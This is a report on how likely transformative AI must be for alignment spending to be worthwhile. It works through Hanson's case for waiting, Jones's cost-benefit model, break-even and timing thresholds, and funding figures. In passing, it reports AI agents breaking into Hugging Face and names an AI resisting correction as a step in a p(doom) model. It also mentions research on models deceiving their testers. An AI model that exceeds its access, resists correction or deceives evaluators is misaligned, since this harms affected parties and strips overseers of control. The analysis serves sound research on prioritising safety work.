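# How probable transformative AI must be for alignment work today to be worthwhile, and what would make such a probability reasonable

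## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the case for it depends on AI that does not exist yet, which would be powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and dangerous if it pursued the wrong goals. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, or whether it will, so anyone who funds alignment research or makes a career of it is taking a gamble. The first question is how likely such AI must be, and how soon, for alignment work today to be worthwhile. The second is what the technology and the economy would have to look like for a probability that high to be reasonable.

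The bet came up in much that form in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the economist by Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. Bergal described research that assumes powerful AI will look a lot like the AI of 2019. Her example was a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which people use a combination of AI systems to check the safety of a slightly smarter one and then repeat the step. Hanson did not object to the scheme. He thought the whole issue was how plausible it was that 2019 techniques would produce broad human-level AI within 20 years, and that the higher someone put that probability, the more the work was worth doing. He put it low because he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

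This is a significant concession because Hanson is a long-standing critic. He agreed that a high enough probability would justify this kind of work, so the remaining dispute is about the probability.

The number needs a fresh estimate, though, because the arguments that still frame the subject date mostly from 2008 to 2019, from Hanson's early debates with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky up to this interview. In 2019 the standard example of progress was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and the present techniques Bergal referred to were deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) and related methods. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, have since taken over the field. This changes how some of Hanson's premises apply. He held that people can do little to solve actual problems until they have concrete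 systems that go wrong, and by 2026 they had some. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI called in the nonprofit Redwood Research after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hanson's 20 years, counted from the interview, end in 2039.

### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition follows one by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which is quoted in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a 2020 talk transcript by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It is based on the AI's effect on the world, whereas other definitions are based on ability. Shlegeris, for example, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something that can do "all the kind of smart stuff that humans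 do".

AGI can arrive years before transformative AI because it may at first cost too much to run. An AI that matches a human thinker but costs $500,000 an hour would count as AGI but change very little, since hardly anybody earns that much. At $10 an hour, it would change nearly everything. Shlegeris suggests imagining a price that starts at $10,000 an hour and halves every 18 months. The price would then take about 15 years to reach $10 (own calculation), so a forecaster who correctly predicted when AGI would arrive could still predict transformative AI 15 years too early. Shlegeris expected the price to fall much faster, which would close most of the gap.

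*Alignment work* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it similarly, as research on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. "AI safety" is a wider label that usually includes policy, advocacy and security too. Almost all counts of people or funding are for AI safety, so figures for alignment work alone are hard to find.

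The *arrival probability*, written p, is the probability that transformative AI arrives within the *planning period*, which is ten years unless a source uses another span. The *conditional risk*, written r, is the probability of a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives and nobody does any further alignment work. The two need separate estimates because they rest on different evidence. For example, faster chips are a reason to raise p but not to change r.

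An estimate of AI risk may use a different baseline from r. AI Impacts asked its interviewees how likely AI was to pose a significant risk in a world without the extra safety efforts inspired by effective altruism, the charity movement behind much of the field. That world still includes any safety work AI companies would do for their own reasons. If such work helps at all, the risk in that world should be lower than r.

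A *timeline* is a person's view of when transformative AI will arrive. People usually quote a single year, often the median, but deciding whether to work on alignment today requires the whole probability distribution over dates, because two people who both say 2060 can disagree greatly about the next ten years. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months, and a slow one takes years. In the most extreme version, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated under the name "Foom", takeoff happens so quickly that people can influence it only before it starts.

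### What "a 10% chance" leaves out

A 10% chance of transformative AI is not a usable estimate without a time frame. Suppose the *hazard rate*, the probability that transformative AI arrives in the coming year given that it has not arrived yet, stays constant. Then a 10% chance within one year implies a 65% chance within ten years. But a 10% chance within fifty years implies only a 2% chance within ten, and a 10% chance within a century implies 1% (own calculations).

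A long average wait can still imply a sizable chance of arrival within a couple of decades. In his interview, Hanson mentions an average wait of two centuries. At a constant hazard rate, that is half a percent a year, or nearly 10% over his own 20-year window (own calculation). Hanson thought a constant rate gave too high an answer, because he expected progress to come in many small steps and thought researchers could tell that they were not close.

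Changing the event can also change a forecast considerably. Hanson recalled a survey that asked when most people would lose their jobs and when computers would be able to do almost everything. Respondents put the job losses about twice as far in the future, although machines that can do everything more cheaply should take the jobs. A usable forecast therefore needs a specific event and date, such as a 10% chance of AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution by the end of 2036.

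### Two decisions

Whether alignment work is worthwhile involves two decisions, though people argue about it as if it were one. The first is whether the work is worth doing at all. It is if p is above the *break-even probability*, the arrival probability at which the expected benefit of the work equals its cost. The second is whether to do the work now instead of later. That depends on the *timing threshold*, the arrival probability above which working now is better than saving the money and people for later. Hanson separates the two decisions at the start of his interview. He says that AI will be a big part of the world when it comes and will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort, but that when to make the effort is a separate question.

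Suppose a donor is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2070 and that it will be dangerous without alignment work. If the work would help, it is worth doing. But p for the next ten years is zero, so the donor can safely wait that long unless the work needs a head start of more than three decades. Shlegeris argues that if AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (a scanned human brain running on a computer) were 20 years away, nobody should be working on AI safety, because emulation would disrupt any concrete plan for the centuries after it.

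The two decisions are easy to confuse. A critic who shows that waiting is better has not shown that the work is worthless. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they infer urgency from the size of the catastrophe alone. Hanson thought a post by Christiano did this, because he read it as giving reasons why the consequences of AI might be especially bad but none for starting early. If people could prevent a catastrophe just as surely and with the same resources by starting in 2040, its size would be no reason to start in 2026.

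### How much work is "substantial"

Neither threshold means much without a specified size of effort, because employing a dozen researchers requires much less justification than spending $12 billion. Three sizes cover the range people argue about.

The smallest is a watch group of a dozen to a hundred people. Despite his doubts, Hanson never wanted the number to be zero, because somebody has to know the subject well enough to notice when the time for it has come. He thought a dozen could be enough for that, and could see a case for a hundred if they also produced ideas of wider interest, as he thought AI-risk researchers had done in decision theory.

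The middle size is a research field of thousands of people. The largest is national spending of 1% of GDP or more, the scale at which the economist Charles Jones has modelled spending to reduce AI risk. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1% is about $300 billion a year.

AI safety work grew beyond the watch group years ago. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. McAleese made an informed guess for each organisation based on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications.

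The figure of 600 overcounts alignment workers in one way and undercounts them in another. About 125 of the 600 work at organisations that McAleese files under evaluations, security or forecasting (own sum from the published list), and much of that work measures or protects AI systems more than it aligns them. But the list includes only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and McAleese concedes that many more staff at such companies may work on safety some of the time. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as McAleese finds organisations that earlier counts missed, and inferred that the true current number is probably 50 to 100% higher than the estimate. If the same is true of the policy count, the whole field had between 1,650 and 2,200 people in 2025.

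It has surely grown since. McAleese fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical side, which alone would reach about 730 people by autumn 2026, counted the same way (own calculation). New organisations are also recruiting heavily. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* passes on a call from the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding, for 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. This one institute hopes to hire about as many people as Hanson thought enough for the whole subject. All this puts the field at the lower edge of the middle size. Another of McAleese's readers puts the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, though that figure came from ChatGPT and is at best a rough guide.

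Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a charitable grants platform, lists the main philanthropic funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The totals are about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026 (own calculation).

The 2026 total overstates funding for alignment. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, for catastrophic risks in general. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and which had not published a list of the grants by November. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give through one another. Programmes for alignment in the narrow sense are far smaller. The Alignment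 Project, an international fund that UK AISI set up, had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants.

The total also excludes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which may well be the largest omission. It leaves out government money too, such as the C$300 million that Canada and Germany are putting into LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that such work by independent groups in China has "basically no money".

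Even at face value, $1.85 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP, and spending of 1% would be some 160 times larger (own calculations). Philanthropy is unlikely to close that gap. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes, which Stan describes as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, but suspects that the big safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI valuations would wipe out a good part of the money. Even if the whole $40 billion came in every year and went to alignment, which nobody expects, it would be only about 0.13% of GDP. Governments, or the AI companies themselves, would need to pay for most of an effort of the largest size.

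## How to calculate the probability at which the work pays

The expected benefit of alignment work is the product of four numbers: the arrival probability p, the conditional risk r, the share of that risk which the work removes, and the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. If f stands for the share removed, V for the value at stake and C for the cost, the work pays when

p × r × f × V > C

Dividing by everything except p gives the break-even probability:

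break-even p = C / (r × f × V)

The rule leaves out some benefits. Work done now may still help if transformative AI arrives after the planning period, and it may make current AI systems more reliable. Counting these benefits would lower the break-even probability somewhat.

Suppose the US government spent 1% of GDP on alignment work for ten years, or about $3 trillion. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. To justify its cost, the programme would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.09 percentage points. With r at 10%, p must then be about 9% if the work removes a tenth of the risk, but 88% if it removes only a hundredth (own calculations). Nobody has measured f, the share of the risk that the work removes, though experts at least give estimates of the risk itself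 and governments publish the value they put on a life.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes the share of AI risk removed depend on how much a country spends. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

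In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and reducing extinction risk. The danger comes once, after T years. If the person spends a share x of income on safety, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, so unlimited spending would reduce the risk to (1 − φ)δ₀. α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. For small values, α is roughly ξ × T.

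Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which can be removed, with ξ = 0.5 and T = 10 years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to his August 2025 slides.

He then works out the willingness to pay, the most that people would give to eliminate the removable risk. A 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. The danger comes ten years later, when that person has 30 years left instead of 40, which lowers the value to $7.5 million. Discounting by 1% a year brings it to about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, so the willingness to pay is 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same, so this equals 60% of a year's GDP.

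Spending is optimal when the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as a dollar of consumption. Jones gives a shortcut for finding that point:

share of GDP to spend ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

At the baseline this is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of GDP. The shortcut is accurate only for small amounts, though. The exact solution is 15.8% a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. For a starting risk of 0.5%, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact solution is 8.3%.

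Optimal spending changes considerably when Jones varies one assumption at a time. It falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk instead of half. Better technology can also lower the optimum. If a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, the optimum is 12.5%, because a smaller sum is enough to remove most of it. These figures count only people alive today. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline optimum to 29.5%.

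Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. A small programme was optimal in fewer than 2% of runs (own calculation), so in this model a country should usually spend either a great deal or nothing.

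It should spend nothing when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. If either ξ or the removable share were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

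Jones's paper has since come out as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios.

### From extinction risk to arrival probability

Jones's condition also gives a break-even risk. The left side is proportional to the risk and equals 3 at a risk of 1%, so it equals 1 at a risk of about 0.33%. Without the approximation for α, the break-even risk is 0.24% (own calculations).

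Jones's δ₀ is the chance of extinction over the whole period. It equals p × r if the catastrophe is extinction and transformative AI is the only source of the risk. Jones does not split the risk this way, so this conversion is not his. The break-even p is 0.33% divided by r, which is 0.67% if r is 50%, 3.3% if r is 10%, 6.7% if r is 5%, and 33% if r is 1%. If money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, each threshold is five times higher, so it rises to 16.7% if r is 10%.

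These thresholds are probably too low, because the model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The effectiveness term assumes that the country pays every year for ten years, but Jones compares the total willingness to pay, 60% of one year's GDP, with the cost of a single year.

Converting the figures to dollars shows how much this matters. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's rate of $100,000 per point (own calculations). In his introduction, Jones does spread the willingness to pay over the years before the danger, and arrives at 5 to 10% of income a year for removing a 1% risk. It is hard to see how removing a third of that risk could justify spending 15.8% a year.

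Counting the cost of all ten years of spending raises the break-even risk tenfold, to 3.3%, or to 2.4% without the approximation. Optimal spending then falls to zero at Jones's baseline and in most of his simulations (own estimates). The problem, if it is one, appears in both the March 2025 working paper and the August slides.

The table gives the break-even p for each version. "Never" means the threshold is above 100%. All the figures are this report's own calculations, made with the approximation.

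| Conditional risk r | Jones's condition as published | A fifth as much removable risk | Published values, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 33% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 33% | never | never |

The last column applies to anyone who accepts Jones's effectiveness figures. On those figures, at an r of 10%, spending on his scale would need a p of 24 to 33%, depending on the approximation, rather than 3.3%.

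Alignment work can still be worthwhile at a much lower p if it is more effective per dollar than Jones assumes. His ξ is a guess about what a country would achieve by spending an entire year's GDP, and on his curve the first billion dollars has hardly more effect than the hundredth billion. A field of about a thousand people may well get more from each extra dollar than his curve implies.

### One more researcher

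The same rule applies to a donor deciding whether to pay for one more year of a researcher's work. Suppose the year costs $500,000, including computing and overheads. Suppose also that people have done 5,000 researcher-years of alignment work so far, and that each doubling of this total cuts the risk by 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 5% in particular is not based on data.

One more year is then about 1/3,500 of a doubling, so it removes about 0.0014% of the risk. If a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people were otherwise certain, this would save about 115,000 lives in expectation. With r at 10%, it saves about 11,500 × p lives.

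The donor could instead give the $500,000 to charities that GiveWell recommends, which can save a life for roughly $5,000, and so save about 100 people. Funding the researcher is the better choice if 11,500 × p is more than 100, which means p is above about 0.9%. The threshold is 0.17% if r is 50%, 1.7% if r is 5%, and 8.7% if r is 1% (own calculations).

The assumption that each doubling of the work removes 5% of the risk implies diminishing returns. Once the field has done 10,000 researcher-years, another year is half as useful, and the break-even p at an r of 10% doubles to 1.7%. The break-even p also rises if a doubling removes less of the risk. At the field's original size, it is 4.3% if a doubling removes 1% of the risk and 43% if it removes 0.1%.

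This example gives 0.9% and Jones's published condition gives 3.3%, but they are close only by coincidence. The donor wants a life saved for every $5,000, while Jones would pay $7.5 million, 1,500 times as much. On the other hand, the donor counts 8 billion lives, while Jones's figures describe a country that pays for its own citizens' safety. The two examples also differ in how much risk a given sum removes. In the researcher example, a billion dollars pays for 2,000 researcher-years, which would remove about 2.4% of the risk. By Jones's baseline figures, it removes about 0.001%, some 2,000 times less (own calculations).

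Swapping the effectiveness figures between the examples changes the result greatly. If a US government that values American lives at $10 million each believed the researcher example's figures, its break-even p would be about 0.01%. If the donor believed Jones's figures, no p would be high enough, even with r at 10%. Whether a p of 5% justifies the work therefore depends mostly on f, which is more uncertain than the timelines people argue about.

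### What governments should pay

Jones himself still thinks governments should spend far more. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend 1% of GDP or more. Jones adds that people don't need to think the risk is 90% to want action, because 1% is enough.

He credits Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley with a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They observe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk even if it gives no weight to future generations. Much of the early case for AI safety relied on longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. A government that rejects this view can still fund the work for the same reason it requires seat belts. By the American standard of $10 million a life, a billion-dollar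 programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about three in ten million (own calculation).

Their argument is stronger than the result of Jones's model because it doesn't depend on his value for ξ. But it does depend on someone showing that a particular programme reduces the risk by a particular amount, however small. Engineers can come close to showing that for asteroids, but they can't yet do so for AI.

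Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the growth that AI could bring, and what the planner would pay to remove the risk. They divide the path to disaster into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, the AI may still resist correction when circumstances change, with probability p₄. The total is

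p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here, p₁ is p, and the other three probabilities combine to give r = p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄). If every step has a probability of 50%, r is 37.5% and the total probability, p × r, is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also construct a sceptical case to match the 0.38% estimate of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They set p₁ at 20% and the other three at 10%, which makes r only 1.9% (own calculation). The 0.38% total is just above Jones's published break-even risk of 0.33%, but far below the 3.3% needed when the cost of all ten years is counted. Growiec and Prettner stress that they chose the values for the steps as illustrations and know of no expert estimates for them.

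Alignment work can directly affect only part of r. Better alignment lowers p₃ and p₄, but whether people hand decisions over to AI in the first place depends heavily on competition between companies and countries, which alignment research does not change.

The planner's answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If even unlimited wealth would add only a limited amount of welfare, the planner pays a lot to reduce the risk and may prefer not to build transformative AI at all. If extra wealth keeps adding welfare without limit, a large enough boom can outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay remarkably large amounts to lower the risk. They consider the first case more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

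Governments pay much less to avoid extinction than these models recommend. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the American programme for deflecting asteroids lowered the risk to the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. That implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. With Chevalier's figure, every threshold in the table is ten times higher (own calculation).

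People may still care about extinction even if the price in practice is low. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny risks hard to judge, and she cites a survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. But she also says people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, whereas Jones has to assume that the two are equally bad.

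Her worry about free-riding is more practical. If alignment research prevents extinction, it protects every country, including those that paid nothing. A country of 10 million people that counts only benefits to its own citizens needs a p 34 times as high as the United States does to justify the same programme (own calculation). The worldwide case for the work can therefore be strong even though nearly every government has a reason to let others pay for it.

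### Objections about what the money buys

The most damaging objection is that the effectiveness figures are guesses. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that Covid killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas with AI even the nature of the investment is unclear. Jones responds with simulations that cover almost the whole range from useless to very effective spending. They show how the answer varies with the guesses, but the 8.1% average depends on treating every value in the range as equally likely, which no evidence supports.

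A newer model has the same weakness. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how an AI company should divide its computing power between better models, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. This removes between a third and nearly half of the risk (own calculation), and the company gives up the equivalent of about two months of customer services. Gan says these numbers come from a scenario built on judgments about risk and are not estimates. Gan's assumptions differ widely from those in Jones's baseline, though both sets look reasonable.

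Lashkari also asks whether decision-makers should use a single best guess. When nobody knows the probabilities, a cautious planner might instead prepare for the worst plausible case. This would raise spending if only the size of the risk were uncertain. But if the effectiveness of the work is just as uncertain, the worst plausible case includes work that achieves nothing, and the planner would spend nothing. Small programmes that test whether the work reduces risk are easier to defend than the largest programme, because their results would narrow the range of f before anybody spent 1% of GDP.

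Money may also fail to buy progress, even if good research does reduce risk. One percent of American GDP is about 160 times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The number of people who can do useful alignment research cannot grow 160-fold in a few years, so much of the extra money would go on higher salaries or weaker projects. This problem doesn't affect the researcher-year example, which covers only the cost of a single addition to the existing field, but that also means its result can't be multiplied up to a national programme.

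Computing power can partly make up for a shortage of researchers, because companies can move chips to safety research much faster than universities can train people. Gan's reference case gives safety 5% of a company's computing power, which leaves plenty of room to expand. But someone still has to think of experiments worth running. AI systems may come to do more of that, which would make it easier to turn money into research, but only if they could be trusted to do alignment work.

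Some alignment work may also speed up the arrival of the AI it is meant to make safe. Training methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which attracts investment. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety budget in advance costs little unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

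The simple rule can include this effect. Suppose the work removes a share f of the conditional risk but raises the arrival probability from p to p + Δ. Total risk changes from p × r to (p + Δ) × r × (1 − f), which is an improvement only if

Δ/p < f/(1 − f)

If the work removes 5% of the conditional risk, it does net harm once it raises p by more than a relative 5.3% or so, for example from 10% to 10.6% (own calculations). A small side effect on capabilities can therefore cancel a small safety benefit. A donor can respond by choosing work with few commercial uses, such as studying how a model might deceive its testers, though even that may lead to better products.

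The inequality is too pessimistic because it treats earlier arrival as purely harmful. In his slides, Jones describes an earlier result on how much risk people should accept for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. Cautious people should accept 2% or less, but about 25% if the AI also halves death rates. People who expect benefits like these will worry less about safety work that speeds up AI.

### Tiny probabilities and background risk

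Doubts about effectiveness, hiring and side effects apply no matter whose lives are counted. Two other objections mainly apply to arguments based on future generations.

One objection is that we should not base decisions on tiny probabilities. At the break-even point of the researcher example, one extra year of work has about a one in 80 million chance of preventing the catastrophe (own calculation). It passes the test only because 8 billion lives are at stake. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because it can make any action look worthwhile, however unlikely to succeed, if the imagined benefit is large enough.

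*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend risking any gain, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous prize. Timid theories permit turning down arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

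Counting only living people removes most of the difficulty. The work can then save at most 8 billion lives, so nobody can justify acting on ever smaller probabilities by imagining an ever larger future. The chance of preventing a catastrophe is also much higher for the whole field than for one researcher. If p and r are both 10%, doubling all the alignment work done so far would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, given the 5% assumption (own calculation). Governments act on smaller chances than that. Chevalier estimates that the asteroid programme reduced the risk to Americans by only about 1 in 80,000. A donor who ignores all chances below one in a million would still refuse to fund the single researcher, but the same rule would stop most people from voting in a national election.

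The other objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is that a high background risk makes removing any one risk less valuable. If humanity survives AI but dies in an engineered pandemic a century later, preventing the AI catastrophe has saved only that century. Growiec and Prettner state in a footnote that with a constant extinction risk of m a year from other causes, humanity can expect to last another 1/m years. At 0.01% a year that is 10,000 years, and at 0.2% it is 500. Removing a one-off 1% risk from AI is then worth 100 expected years of human survival in the first case and 5 in the second (own calculations). So the higher someone thinks the risk from other causes is, the weaker their longtermist argument for working on AI.

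The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" after which the risk falls sharply, so surviving AI would secure a long future. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks the best argument for such a fall is an economic model in which rising consumption causes the risk and a growing safety effort brings it back down. He objects that new technology, not consumption, probably causes the most worrying risks, that more safety work may not be enough to contain them, and that real societies may not behave as well as the model's. He also thinks spreading to other planets would reduce some dangers but probably not the worst ones.

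*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a similar effect on motivation. People who take extinction risk seriously expect to have less of a future, which makes them more impatient and so weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

Background extinction risk hardly matters if only living people count. For someone with 40 years left to live, a further risk of 0.2% a year shortens expected remaining life by 4%, to about 38.4 years (own calculation). Jones's thresholds would rise by about the same percentage. But the same 0.2% cuts the longtermist value of preventing an AI catastrophe by 95% compared with a background risk of 0.01%. It is therefore safer to base the calculation on living people, even for those who also care about the far future.

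## How to decide between working now and waiting

Alignment work that is worth its cost today may be worth more if people do it later. A donor with $500,000 for a year of research could instead invest it and hire a researcher in 2046, when the money will buy more and people will know more about the AI they need to make safe. The better choice depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive before then, and on how much of today's work would still be useful if it arrives later.

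### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson would normally wait for a problem to appear in a substantial form before working on it. He gave AI Impacts two general reasons. First, people will know more later. In 2019 they did not know how advanced AI would be structured, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Second, saving resources now leaves more to work with later. His 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later.

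Hanson also thinks that useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers who build a nuclear plant can study accidents that have never happened because they have the plans and can work out what follows if a particular pipe bursts. He said people almost never manage this with an abstract description. Most technologies also fail often and on a small scale, so people can learn from real failures, as they do from car crashes.

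In the 2022 post he applies this to losing control of AI. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company and ignored its investors could do more damage. But human managers sometimes ignore their investors too, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards against this, along with liability insurance for harm to bystanders, would mostly be enough.

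Bergal asked Hanson about field-building, or recruiting and training researchers now so that a capable field exists when it is needed. Hanson told her to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They would have achieved nothing by founding a field for it. He thought a field was worth building only if the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it, and that being off by a factor of ten would be "crazy".

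He did want a small watch group, and he suggested that experts list the problems AI cannot yet solve and record how many it later solves, so that they could tell others when to start building the field. He also accepted that the Foom scenario would justify early work. But in 2022 he was puzzled that many AI risk experts rejected that scenario and still wanted to start right away.

### A two-period model

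A simple model, built for this report, shows what the choice depends on. In it, transformative AI arrives early (within the planning period) with probability p, or late (after it) with probability 1 − p. A donor can spend a sum on alignment work now or save it for the late period.

Work done now is worth m if AI arrives early and k if it arrives late. Saved resources are worth nothing if AI arrives early, because nobody has spent them yet, and g if it arrives late. The expected value of working now is pm + (1 − p)k, and the expected value of saving is (1 − p)g. Working now is therefore better when

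p/(1 − p) > (g − k)/m

Solving for p gives the timing threshold:

p = (g − k)/(g − k + m)

m is high if few people are working on the problem and they have not yet done the most useful things. It is close to zero if nothing people can do within ten years would help.

The value of k depends on how the usefulness of the work changes over time. A method for making a 2026 language model more honest may be worth little in 2060 if nobody uses language models then, while a researcher who trains other researchers may be worth more in 2060 than today.

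The value of g combines investment returns with better knowledge and better tools. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows 2.7-fold in 20 years, so a small gain in knowledge is enough to bring g to 3 (own calculation).

The table shows the threshold for four sets of values, all of them illustrative (own calculations).

| Assumption | m | k | g | Timing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's work loses half its value by the late period | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 71% |
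| The same, but work is ten times as valuable if AI arrives early | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 20% |
| Today's work gains value over time, almost as fast as savings | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Today's work gains at least as much value as savings | any | 3 or more | 3 | none |

In the last row, working now is better however unlikely an early arrival is.

For most kinds of research, Hanson's conclusion follows from his timeline. He mentioned an average wait of two centuries, which puts p for ten years at 5% at most, so working now is better only if (g − k)/m is below about 0.05. Even with m at 10, k would have to be within about half a unit of g (own calculation). If k is lower than that, a researcher-year with a break-even probability of 0.9% would still be worth paying for, but the donor would do better to postpone it.

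The model assumes that the savings survive, but they may not. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that funders should probably spend more now. It named the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role in reducing AI risk, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022. For a donor who expects to lose a third of the savings in a similar way, g falls from 3 to 2, and the first threshold in the table falls from 71% to 60% (own calculation).

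### Which work keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out which kinds of work are better done early. He starts from an effect he calls nearsightedness, which is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may find out afterwards that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. If k is a tenth of g, g is 3 and m is 1, the timing threshold is 73% (own calculation).

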